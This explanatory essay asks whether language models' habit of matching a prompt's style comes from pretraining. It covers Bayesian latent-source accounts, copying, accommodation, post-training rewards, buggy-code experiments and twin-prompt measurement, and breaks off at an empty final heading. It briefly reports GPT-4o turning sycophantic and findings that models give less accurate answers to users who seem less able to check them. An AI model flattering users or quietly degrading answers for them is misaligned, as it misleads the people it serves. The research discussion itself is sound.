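# Where language models' associations between input style and output style come from, and how to measure them

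## What it means to say a model has learned a style association

A language model has learned a style association if the style of its output depends on the style of its input when the content of the input stays the same. For example, a user could write a careful request, "Could you explain why bread dough has to rise twice, and whether I can leave out the second rise?", or a sloppy one, "why does bread dough gotta rise twice lol can i skip the 2nd one". Two prompts like these, which ask for the same thing in different styles, are twin prompts. Someone who has used chatbots for a while may expect the careful twin to get a paragraph of complete sentences about yeast and gas, and the sloppy one to get something like "yep you can, it'll just come out denser". Someone else may expect the same tidy paragraph both times, because companies train their assistants to write that way.

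When a model's reply matches the style of the request, people usually attribute this to training. Casual writing tends to appear near other casual writing in the training text, so the model learns to answer casual requests casually. This explanation is plausible, but it is a claim about training, so nobody can check it by looking at replies alone.

### Style, register and the stages of training

Style is how a text is written, including its formality, spelling, dialect, sentence form and layout, as distinct from its subject and what it asserts. Linguists also use the related term register, which *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) defines as a variety of language that goes with a specific context of production, such as news, chat or academic prose. The sloppy bread question is in the chat register, but misspellings can occur in any register, so style and register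 are not interchangeable.

Web text contains large amounts of writing in many registers. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large English web collection using labels from an automatic classifier. It found roughly 695 billion tokens from wikis and information sites, 545 billion from news and blogs, 314 billion from discussion forums and 32 billion from interviews and speeches, with some documents falling under more than one label. Training on such a collection exposes a model to plenty of informal writing as well as edited writing.

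A token is a chunk of text, often a word or a piece of a word, that the model handles as a unit. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. To produce text, the program picks a token from the predicted distribution, adds it to the end and repeats. The spelling and punctuation of a prompt stand to the right of the bar along with its subject, so any of them can shift the probabilities of the reply.

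Pretraining is the first and longest stage of this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from every stage. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They followed this with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", concentrated on code, mathematics and question answering, and a shorter stage that trained them to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the bread question, a base model might answer it, add a second question, or write the rest of a forum thread.

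Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to requests. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers supply pairs of replies to the same prompt, and training raises the likelihood of the preferred reply relative to the other. Ettinger and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well, for instance when a program confirms the answer to a math problem. Any of these stages could change how the style of the prompt affects the style of the reply. For example, DPO teaches the model to write tidily for everyone if the preferred replies are tidy whatever the prompt looks like, or to echo the user's style if the preferred replies tend to do so.

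The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. Their base model was therefore already trained on text made to teach assistants, so if it matches the style of a prompt, ordinary web pages are only one possible source of that behavior.

A model has a style association if training has left it with a distribution $p(r \mid c, s)$ over reply styles $r$ that changes when the prompt's style $s$ changes but its content $c$ stays the same. Convergence is the observed tendency of replies to resemble the style of the text they answer. It may result from a style association, which may in turn result from pretraining, though both could have other causes.

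### Who relies on the assumption

The plainest statement of the idea comes from *Prompt Engineering Tips and Tricks with GPT-3* (2021), a guide to OpenAI's 2020 model written when people worked mostly with models that simply continued documents. It advises users to fix their spelling because "documents rarely change writing style halfway through". Its author reports often seeing badly written prompts and expects GPT-3 to continue their errors in the completion. The author also suspects that such prompts lead to worse reasoning, because few documents on the internet are badly written but well reasoned. The guide offers no data for either point.

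Zvi Mowshowitz stated the idea most generally in the newsletter issue *AI 16 AI in the UK*: "a token predictor will vibe off of all vibes and match." On this view, the output matches the writer's apparent intelligence just as it matches other qualities of the input.

Current advice is narrower. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends matching the style of the prompt to the style of the desired output. The recommendation is for users who still have trouble getting the format they asked for, and it says only that a prompt's formatting "might influence" the response. Its one example is that removing markdown (the symbols that produce headings, bold type and bullet points) from the prompt can reduce the amount of markdown in the reply. An earlier Anthropic guide, for the Claude 4 models, gave nearly the same advice. The company has kept it through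 several generations of models, which suggests that somebody there finds it useful, but neither version gives a measurement. Neither version mentions pretraining, so any conclusion about the training text is the reader's own inference.

The writer known as Janus made a much bolder claim, that good writing is "absolutely instrumental" to getting smart responses from base models. Carrigan reproduces the remark from Mowshowitz's newsletter in *ChatGPT as responding to markers of 'intelligence'*. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulators* describes Janus as one of the biggest early enthusiasts for GPT-3 and the primary author of the collection it introduces. The evidence for the claim is Janus's own experience of repeatedly using language models to improve the writing in prompts, without yet reaching the point where better writing stopped helping.

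Janus gave two reasons, and only the first involves a style association. The prompt has to show signs of a capable writer. It also has to start a sequence of words that the model can continue effectively, and Janus gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A well-organized prompt might help for the second reason alone, regardless of which styles occur together on the internet. Carrigan suspects only that consistent use of a field's technical terms quickly establishes what the prompt is about. That would be an effect of vocabulary on subject matter, and it could occur even if the prompt were badly punctuated.

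Janus's claim is about the quality of base models' answers, while Anthropic's is about how finished assistants format theirs. Evidence for one claim would give little support to the other.

### Four claims inside one explanation

"It learned that from its training text" sounds like one claim. It contains four:

1. The training text contains the correlation: the style of one passage predicts the style of the passage that follows or answers it, beyond what the shared topic would predict.
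2. The model learned its association from that text.
3. The association survives post-training.
4. The surviving association drives the replies that people see.

One could check whether the text contains the correlation by examining documents, without running a model. The register counts of Myntti and colleagues are a start, since they show that the text includes large amounts of different kinds of writing, but they do not show whether a sloppy question tends to get a sloppy answer. On a help forum, a regular may well give a patient, carefully punctuated reply to a beginner's hurried question. The observation that documents keep to one style is mostly about a single author continuing to write, while a chatbot replies to someone else's writing. The correlation within one author's writing could be quite different from the correlation between question and answer, which is the one a chatbot would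 need.

Even if the text contains the correlation, the model's habit may come from elsewhere, for example from the instruction data in midtraining or from a general tendency to repeat recent tokens, which can look like style matching when those tokens are slang or bullet points. The direct test is to change the text, retrain the model and see whether the association changes too.

Finding out whether an association survives post-training requires comparing the same model before and after. Outsiders can do this only where developers have published the intermediate checkpoints, as Ettinger and colleagues did. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models' use of what they represent internally, followed three open models, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus, through their training stages. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), on replying in the user's own variety of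 English, lists base, SFT and DPO checkpoints for several model families. Olmo 3 is especially convenient because one of its lines of post-training applies reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT first. Even so, equal amounts of matching before and after would not quite prove survival, because SFT could erase the old association and teach the model a similar one from its own examples.

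The last claim is about the product people use, which includes more than the trained model. Chatbot companies usually add a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, published a leaked one in which OpenAI told the model to "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." If a ChatGPT user noticed casual replies to casual messages that spring, the model may have been following this instruction. Without it, the same model might have matched the user's style less or just as much, and we can't tell which from the leaked text.

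The explanation is meant to account for why a model's replies match the style of its input, so the matching itself can't prove that the training text contained the correlation, that the model learned the habit from that text, or that the habit survived post-training. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) finds that models converge on the style of a dialogue, well above a random control, and leaves the causes to future work.

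This holds even when the correlation is very strong. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of January 2026 has a section called "How humans prompt is how Claude responds". For a sample of a million conversations, Claude estimated how many years of education a reader would need to understand the user's prompts, and did the same for the replies. The average estimates for prompts and replies correlated at $r = 0.925$ across 117 countries and at $r = 0.928$ across 50 US states. The report concludes that Claude tends to respond in a sophisticated way only when users write sophisticated prompts.

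But these are averages over places, and places differ in what people ask about. In the report, prompts and replies about software development both came out at 13.8 years, while prompts about managing everyday life came out at 9.1 and replies at 9.4. Suppose countries differ only in their mix of these two topics, with a share $q$ of requests about software, and the prompt's style has no effect on the model's replies. A country's average is then $9.1 + 4.7q$ years for prompts and $9.4 + 4.4q$ years for replies. Every country falls on one straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1 even though the model has no style association. The real data surely contain more than this, but topic alone could produce a correlation as large as the one Anthropic found. Claude also rated both sides, so any bias that affects its ratings of prompts and replies alike would raise the correlation further.

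If an assistant answers both bread questions with the same tidy paragraph, we also can't conclude that its base model lacked a style association. The base model may have had a strong one that post-training has hidden or removed.

### Style, quality and content

So far "matching" has meant that the style of the prompt changes the style of the reply. People often mention two other effects alongside it. The prompt's style might change how good the answer is, so that the sloppy bread question gets a wrong account of what the second rise does. It might also change the answer's recommendations or opinions, so that the sloppy question gets a no-knead recipe for beginners or warmer agreement with the plan to skip a step. Each of the three effects can occur without the others. For instance, misspelled words break into unusual tokens, which could cause a model to get the facts wrong while still writing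 polished prose.

The GPT-3 guide moves within one paragraph from style to quality, from spelling errors that continue to reasoning that gets worse. The conversation around Janus's remark goes further, with a reply from Riley Goodside that cites a 2022 Anthropic paper as evidence that models give worse answers to people who seem unskilled. The passage Goodside quotes reports that larger models answer less accurately when the user "clearly indicates" being less able to evaluate the answers. That depends on what the prompt states about the user and need not involve its style. Goodside also presents the result as a finding about base models, while the quoted passage points to the preference models that score replies during reinforcement learning, in post-training. The evidence therefore concerns the effect of a user's stated ability on accuracy, rather than the effect of input style on output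 style, and may also concern a different stage of training.

Something similar happened with OpenAI's system prompt, which came to light because an update to GPT-4o had made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and praised whatever they said. The prompt's line about matching the user's vibe looked like the cause, but OpenAI later said it wasn't, as Willison noted in an update. A chatbot can match a user's style without flattering them, for example by using their slang while telling them that their plan is bad.

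The effects on style and quality are also hard to separate in measurement. The reply "Yep you can, it'll just come out denser" is more casual than a paragraph on yeast, but it also leaves out the explanation that the user asked for. A grader who marks it down may be reacting to the missing explanation or only to the tone. The years-of-education estimate is ambiguous in the same way, because long words and hard subjects both raise it. An experimenter has to compare replies with the same content to measure the effect on style, and score the facts separately from the prose to measure the effect on quality. A company could train its assistant to write equally polished prose to everybody without closing a gap in accuracy, and users who typed sloppy questions would then have less reason to suspect that gap.

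## Why training on text could link input style to output style

The pretraining explanation is based on the GPT-3 guide's observation that documents rarely change style partway through. Most have one author or follow one house style, so the opening of a forum post is good evidence of how the rest will sound. The opening is evidence of the post's latent source (its author, genre or website), which the text may never name.

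Training favors parameters that use the style of a document's opening as evidence about its source, because a better guess about the source gives a better prediction of the next token. When someone uses the model, their prompt takes the place of the opening. A model that has learned to continue casual openings casually will do the same with a casual prompt, even if nobody asks it to match. Saying that the model "infers" the source means only that its predictions change roughly as a person's would if they were reasoning about the source.

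### A worked example

Suppose a corpus comes from two equally common sources. 70% of sentences in source A contain a contraction, such as "don't" or "it'll", compared with 20% in source B. Within each source, whether one sentence has a contraction doesn't affect whether the next one does.

Without any context, the chance that a sentence contains a contraction is 45%. If the first sentence of a document contains one, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the document comes from source A:

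$$P(A \mid \text{contraction}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.778.$$

The chance of a contraction in the second sentence is then $0.778 \times 0.7 + 0.222 \times 0.2 \approx 0.589$. If the first sentence has no contraction, the probability of source A falls to 0.273 and the chance of a contraction in the second sentence is 0.336. This gap of 25 percentage points arises because both sentences come from the same source and the first is evidence of which source that is, not because the first influences the second or the second imitates it.

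We can measure the gain in prediction by the average loss, in natural logarithms, on guessing whether the second sentence has a contraction. The loss is 0.688 for a model that ignores the first sentence, 0.656 for one that uses it as above, and 0.556 for one given the true source. A single sentence of context therefore provides about a quarter of the improvement that being given the source would.

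More context makes the source easier to infer. Each sentence with a contraction multiplies the odds of source A by $0.7/0.2 = 3.5$, and each sentence without one multiplies them by $0.3/0.8 = 0.375$. After four sentences with contractions, the odds are 150 to 1 and the predicted chance of another contraction is 0.697. That chance can never exceed 0.7, the rate in source A, whereas a mechanism that simply raised the probability of whatever had just occurred could exceed it.

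One style feature can also be evidence that a different one will follow. Suppose source A puts "lol" in 10% of its sentences and source B never does. The chance of "lol" in the next sentence is 7.8% after one sentence with a contraction and 2.7% after one without. The context contains no "lol" in either case, so copying can't explain the difference.

### From continuing a text to answering it

In the example, one source writes both sentences. A chatbot answers someone else's, so the account needs a source that covers both sides of an exchange, such as a forum with its own habits. If $z$ stands for that source, $s$ and $c$ for the style and content of the prompt, and $r$ for the style of the reply, then

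$$p(r \mid s, c) = \sum_z p(r \mid z, c)\, p(z \mid s, c).$$

The prompt's style affects the reply only by changing where the text is likely to come from. A sloppy question makes it more likely that the text comes from a casual forum, where most answers are casual no matter who asked.

The latent-source account predicts only that a model will reproduce the pairings of input and output style in its corpus, and the styles in those pairings do not always match. If forum regulars mostly answer sloppy questions carefully, the same inference leads from a sloppy question to a careful reply.

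### The account in small models

The best-known formal version concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use a prompt that lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". No ordinary document looks like this list, but short biographies often go from a name to a nationality. The explanation is that the model infers a "concept" shared by the examples and continues according to it:

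$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

This is the rule behind the contraction example, with an integral over many concepts in place of a sum over two sources.

For their proof, Xie and colleagues assumed that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each. The document's concept determines the probabilities of moving between states. Given $n$ examples in the prompt, a wrong concept $\theta$ receives a weight proportional to $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$ relative to the right one, where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the wrong concept and the right one. If that average converges to a negative value for every wrong concept, their weights approach zero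 as examples accumulate, and the model's predictions become as accurate as possible.

A prompt made of unrelated examples contains jumps, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", that are improbable under every concept. These jumps make the concept harder to infer, but Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds when each example provides more information about the concept than the jumps obscure. Longer examples help because they contain more normal text per jump. A similar result may hold for chat prompts, which also differ in form from most web pages.

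They then trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. When the training text came from only one concept, extra examples made no difference. Training on random transitions also failed, even though it exposed the model to every possible pair of neighboring tokens. Prompts built from concepts missing from the training text failed too. In this setting, then, the model learned to use context because its training documents differed from one another and each was internally consistent.

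These experiments did not involve style. A concept in them governs everything about a document's token sequence, while a style association requires the model to carry over how a text is written without carrying over its content. Xie and colleagues mention splitting concepts into semantics and syntax as a possible extension, which would come closer to modeling style.

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that language models sometimes infer approximate beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the context, and that these inferred properties then affect the text they generate. The author here plays the role that a concept plays in Xie and colleagues' account. The paper demonstrates the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. One kind believes the propositions in a set $\mathcal{A}$, another believes those in a different set $\mathcal{B}$,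 and the third believes all of them, even those that contradict each other. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 such articles without telling it who wrote which. A linear classifier reading the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average internal state for articles by the first kind of author, 89% of the propositions it generated were ones such authors would write. The second result matters more, because a network could contain information about the author without using it to write.

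Andreas also collects evidence from natural text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews and found one unit that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Setting that unit's value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. Lin and colleagues raised the share of truthful answers to a set of misleading questions from about 38% to 58% by attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith". But the prompt also described the professor as wanting to be truthful, so it was partly an instruction. Andreas says that such results show "narrow slices" of an author's state, each useful for a specific task, and that models often fail to keep an author consistent.

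### Tests on larger models

If larger models work this way, evidence in the prompt should accumulate along a predictable curve. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave the model up to 128 exchanges in which an assistant answered yes-or-no questions as a particular persona, such as a narcissistic one, and measured the probability that the next answer would also fit the persona.

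Their model adds the log of the prior odds on the persona to the log of the evidence from the exchanges, and converts the sum to a probability. It predicts an S-shaped curve, in which the probability changes little at first, then shifts rapidly, then levels off. On held-out data, its predictions correlated with the language model's probabilities at $r = 0.98$, averaged over five personas. The model fits Llama only if the evidence grows more slowly than the number of exchanges, unlike in the contraction example, where each independent sentence adds its full weight to the log odds.

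This is good evidence for belief-like updating, but the exchanges showed the assistant's own earlier answers. The experiment therefore tested whether a speaker stays in character, whereas a style association requires the model to respond to how someone else writes.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a property that any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. In the contraction example, suppose the model has read one sentence with a contraction and writes the second sentence itself. Its predicted chance of a contraction in the third sentence, averaged over everything it might write in the second, should still be 0.589, because the model can't learn anything about the source from text it made up.

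Falck and colleagues gave models sequences resembling coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve, and simple statements about patients' symptoms and diseases. After seeing 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 as the main exception. Failures became frequent when they generated 100 more. On one of the bell-curve tests, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. They conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false.

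That seems right for exact Bayesian inference on such data, but a style association only requires the prompt's style to move the predictions in roughly the right direction. The failures would still matter for long replies, because a model with this kind of drift could start a reply slightly casually, treat its own sentences as new evidence and become more casual as it goes. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results by separating the "Bayes gap", the distance between a trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, from the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor would have. A model can have a substantial Bayes gap and still be worth describing as an approximation to the ideal predictor.

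### Other ways to get a matching reply

A language model can match the style of its input by copying patterns from recent tokens. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, contain attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of these, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. If every line of a prompt starts with a hyphen, induction heads make a hyphen more likely after a line break in the reply, because hyphens followed the earlier line breaks. The model can match the prompt's layout this way without representing its source or register.

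Models learn to copy in pretraining too, because names and phrases recur within documents. Style matching in a base model is therefore equally good evidence for copying and for the latent-source account. The "lol" calculation suggests a better test: look for casual markers in the reply that the prompt never used, which strict copying gives no reason to expect. The test would be less decisive if an attention head responded to similar tokens as well as identical ones. LSTMs, an older type of network without attention heads, did better than transformers on the artificial text of Xie and colleagues, so inference from context can develop without induction heads, at least in small networks.

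Speakers tend to pick up each other's wording, which linguists call accommodation. Pretraining text includes recorded dialogue, so a model could learn to predict that one speaker will adapt to another, and could then apply this when its own turn comes. Two speakers' styles can also match because they share a source, such as a forum with its own habits. Comparing one person's replies to several others can distinguish these explanations, because a forum regular who adapts writes more casually to casual members than to formal ones, while one who only follows the forum's habits writes the same way to everybody.

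*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) measured how much people and ChatGPT adapt to the style of the message they are answering. It scores adaptation as the probability that a reply has a feature when the previous message had it, minus the overall probability that a reply has it. For common function words such as pronouns and articles, people scored between 0.020 and 0.036 across everyday conversations, technical support chats and conversations with ChatGPT. ChatGPT scored 0.068. Learning the human rate from dialogue would explain at most about half of ChatGPT's score. Post-training or some other cause may have added the rest, but Blevins did not try to separate these.

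Human scores on this measure also need careful interpretation. If an analyst pooled the two sources in the contraction example, the score would be $0.589 - 0.45 = 0.139$, even though nobody in the example adapts to anyone else.

**Rewards for matching in post-training.** The people who write examples for supervised fine-tuning may compose both the request and the answer, in which case one person's habits appear on both sides. They may also think that a casual question deserves a casual answer. Preference ratings could have a larger effect than one might guess. Suppose two replies differ only in style, and raters choose the matching one 60% of the time. In the ideal case, where training fits these choices exactly, DPO multiplies the odds of the matching reply by

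$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a setting that limits how far the model moves from its starting point. At the common value $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. Actual training may stop well before that, but a mild taste among raters could clearly produce a strong habit in the model. The same arithmetic works against matching if raters mildly prefer polished prose for everyone. Post-training can't be the only cause, since *Do language models accommodate their users?* finds that base models generally converge more than their instruction-tuned versions.

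**Inference about the user.** A model may infer who is asking and write for that reader. For an adult who types casually, this account predicts much the same reply as the latent-source account. The predictions differ when a good answer would not share the question's style. Suppose a language learner writes "why bread must to rise two time?" A model continuing the likely source might produce more learner's English, while one writing for the likely reader might use short, simple and correct sentences. Similarly, a model writing for the reader should give a child an adult's answer in easy words. One test is to state the user's background in the prompt and keep the style fixed. If the statement changes the reply as much as the style did, the model is probably responding to the reader.

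**A less clear request.** This explanation applies only to answer quality. Careless writing often leaves out details, and misspellings can hide which word the user meant. A model may then answer the wrong question, as a person might, without having learned that careless writers get worse answers. If so, the errors should look like misunderstandings, and they should mostly disappear if someone restates the request clearly before the model answers.

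### Buggy code

Code is convenient for studying whether poor input leads to poor output, because a program can run the output and check it. The classic experiment is in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, a GPT model further trained on public code from GitHub. Each test problem had a written description of a function and a set of tests. The experimenters wrote a subtly wrong solution to each of 30 problems, with errors such as stopping a count one step too early. They then gave Codex new problems preceded by three examples with correct solutions, three examples with buggy solutions, or no examples.

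Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding an instruction to write correct code "even if the previous code contains bugs" did not remove the effect. The description of the new problem was identical across conditions, so an unclear request can't explain the difference. Copying doesn't easily explain it either, since the bugs were in solutions to other problems. Chen and colleagues thought the strangeness of the input was unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of code with bugs of this kind.

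The remaining explanation is something like a latent source, where the model continues the code as a careless programmer would. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, explains the result this way. According to the paper, buggy code in the training corpus is "likely followed by more code with bugs", so predicting bugs may imitate the data better. The explanation is sensible, but it relies on an unmeasured claim about the corpus, as does the usual explanation of style matching.

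A more recent experiment suggests a different conclusion. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that explore a collection of code and add to it. It is the closest recent counterpart to the Codex experiment, though it concerns security flaws and uses fully post-trained models. In one part, agents completed missing sections of real C and C++ projects while the experimenters varied only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. On average, the share of secure results was 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. As with Codex, a warning in the prompt not to bring in bugs from existing code helped, but every agent still did worse in the insecure projects.

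In another part, agents wrote new web applications next to finished ones that they didn't need to use. Insecure neighbors lowered the share of new applications that were correct and secure by an average of 3.4 points compared with having no neighbors. This happened mainly when the new application could have the same kind of flaws as its neighbors. Otherwise, the changes were small and inconsistent, even though the prompt told agents to follow the existing style.

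If the agents had inferred that the author was careless, any kind of carelessness nearby should have made their code less secure. The result fits better with agents using nearby code as a template, including its flaws. Their explanations support this reading, since they cited a similarly vulnerable piece of code in 76.5% of cases when asked why they had written the vulnerable C and C++ code as they did. These explanations may be wrong, so the comparison between kinds of flaw is stronger evidence. That comparison doesn't establish what happened in Codex, an older model that had to continue a text and had no project to explore.

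Other experiments with code show that models can follow buggy code with more buggy code for different reasons. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) placed a bug inside the function that the model had to finish. On one test set, models solved between 41.1% and 54.9% of problems at the first attempt without the bug, and between 0.5% and 3.1% with it. Sometimes the models wrote the usual completion as if the bug weren't there, and sometimes they seemed to react to it but couldn't find a way around it. Both failures could happen without the model imitating careless authors.

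Memorization also contributes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), 44.44% of the bugs that models produced were identical to bugs from the history of the code they were completing. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) finds that models produced buggy versions more often than fixed ones although their training data contained fewer bugs than fixes overall, so counting bugs in the corpus would have given the wrong prediction. Exposure still mattered, since the tendency was stronger where the model had seen only the buggy version. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reviews 114 papers on how flaws in training data relate to flaws in generated code, and still lists controlled attribution among the open needs.

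All of these experiments varied whether the existing code was correct or secure. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, varied something closer to code style. They made pairs of projects that behaved the same, with one version tidy and the other full of duplicated logic, tangled functions or dead code. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version. Its success rate did not change, but on the tidy versions it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often.

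Both researchers work for SonarSource, whose software measured the tidiness, so a finding that untidy code makes agents fail would have suited the company better. The extra rereading suggests that messy code was harder for the agent to process and that it compensated with more work, as the unclear-input explanation would predict. The study did not measure whether the agent also wrote messier code in the messy projects, which would have been the coding equivalent of style matching.

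### What each explanation predicts

The explanations can all be true of the same model, so a useful test is one for which they predict different results. The table compares their predictions for three such tests. The last column shows what each predicts if someone shuffled the answers in the pretraining corpus among questions on the same topic and left the post-training data unchanged. A question's style would then no longer predict the style of its answer, but each answer would still have a consistent style.

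| Explanation | Base models | Style markers absent from the prompt | Pretraining corpus with the pairing broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent source | Match, if the corpus pairs like with like | Become more likely if they are typical of the same source | Matching in replies weakens; one author's text still continues in its own style |
| Copying recent tokens | Match | No change, unless heads also respond to similar tokens | Matching continues, because text still repeats itself |
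| People adapting in dialogue | Match in conversations, at about the human rate | May become more likely, if people adapt their general tone as well as their words | Matching in replies weakens |
| Rewards in post-training | Little or no matching, unless pretraining included instruction data | Become more likely if writers or raters favored them | Matching in the finished assistant continues |
| Inference about the user | Adjust to the reader when the text looks like a conversation | Follow the reader's needs, and may differ from the prompt's style | Weakens if the model learned it from those pairs; continues if it learned it elsewhere |
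| Less clear request (quality only) | Less accurate answers | No prediction about style | Accuracy gap continues |

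## How to measure style matching in a model's replies

To test the explanations in the table, an experimenter has to measure how much the style of a prompt changes the style of the reply. The basic experiment is to send a model twin prompts, which mean the same thing but differ in style, and compare the replies. The experimenter chooses features of style, writes the twins, checks that their meanings match, collects replies, removes text copied from the prompts, scores the rest and compares the scores with baselines. A mistake at any step can make replies seem to match the prompt's style when they don't, or hide matching that exists.

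### Choosing what to count

Research on human conversation mostly counts function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions. People need these words whatever the topic and rarely notice how often they use them. *Chameleons in imagined conversations* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee, 2011) counted nine families of function words, 451 words in total, from the Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) dictionary.

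Function-word measures can miss the style being studied. *Answering in the User's Variety* tested two of them on replies to users of different varieties of English, and the scores differed by less than 0.04 between varieties. The relevant differences were in spelling, vocabulary and grammar. For example, a speaker of African American English (AAE) may write "who keep dragging me" where Standard English has "who keeps dragging me", and both phrases have the same function words. The researchers therefore built a separate detector for each feature of each variety.

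A broader choice is the set of 67 grammatical and lexical features that the linguist Douglas Biber introduced in 1988. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare model-written and human texts in five registers. The counts become stable only at about 400 tokens, so they don't suit a short reply like "yep you can, it'll just come out denser". For such replies, one has to count common features or pool many replies.

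Nouns are a poor measure of style matching because a reply about dough has to mention dough. Blevins scored nouns as well as function words, and where possible kept only nouns with a synonym, so that each one reflected a choice between words. That helps, but a noun score still mostly reflects wording and subject, so it belongs in a separate column.

### Writing the twins

*Answering in the User's Variety* starts from 287 requests for advice, creative writing, instructions, opinions, small talk and explanations, and uses rules to rewrite each one into six varieties of English and into informal and formal Standard English. Rules change only what they are written to change. A language model's rewrites are more natural, but they may also add a greeting, drop a detail or clear up an ambiguity. If a model rewrites one version in a pair, it should rewrite the other too, so that both carry the same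 marks of rewriting.

Rules can still change the meaning. In AAE, "she be working" means she usually works, so a rule that replaced every "is" with "be" would turn a question about today into one about somebody's habits. The best check is to show both twins to people who know the variety and ask whether a good answer to one would also be a good answer to the other. Style and meaning can't always be separated. The "lol" in the sloppy bread question is a feature of style, but it also suggests the person isn't very worried about the bread. Changing one feature at a time, such as capitalization, at least shows which features affect the result.

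Rules also produce combinations that nobody would write, and a model might react to their oddness. The researchers didn't match the frequency of their features to real writing, and nobody rated the rewritten requests for naturalness. As a check, they repeated the experiment with 225 AAE tweets that people had translated into Standard English. *Answering in the User's Variety* reports similar results for post-trained models.

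The researchers excluded a pair of tweets if the model refused to answer either version, which removed 22% of the pairs for one model. That model refused 17% of the Standard English tweets and 12% of the AAE ones. The score therefore covers only the pairs in which the model answered both versions, and leaves out the difference in refusal rates, which is also a difference in treatment.

### Sampling replies and removing copied text

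Both twins need the same system prompt, and it shouldn't mention style. If it asks for a casual reply, the experiment measures whether the model can write casually when told to. That ability is worth measuring separately, because a model that never matches the input style may be unable to write in it or may not do so by default.

Models choose tokens partly at random, so one reply per prompt isn't enough. *Answering in the User's Variety* uses six replies per prompt for most of its open models. Replies to the same request tend to resemble one another, so 1,000 replies to ten requests provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent replies would. The paper accounts for this by repeatedly resampling the requests to calculate its error bars.

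They cut replies off at 400 tokens, and 67% to 79% of replies from post-trained models reached that limit. The cutoff could have affected the reported scores if style changed late in a reply, but raising it to 1,024 tokens changed them by at most 0.006.

The framing of the prompt mattered far more. With a base model, an experimenter must choose what kind of document the request appears in. The researchers tried the bare request, the formatting that chat models use, and a transcript headed as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. On a scale where 1 means that replies differ in style as much as the requests do, the base version of OLMo-2-7B scored 0.413 for informality with the chat formatting and 0.023 with the transcript. Scores from two models are therefore comparable only if both models were given the same framing.

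The next step is to remove copied text. A reply that opens by repeating "can i skip the 2nd one" contains the user's lowercase "i" and "2nd", but the model has only quoted the user. *Answering in the User's Variety* scores only *novel spans*, the tokens outside quotation marks and outside any four-word run that also appears in the request.

This filter catches quotation but misses shorter copying. If the user writes "lol" and the reply contains "lol", the word counts as novel unless the three words around it match too. The earlier test, which looks for casual features that the prompt never used, is therefore still needed.

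### Comparing a reply with its prompt

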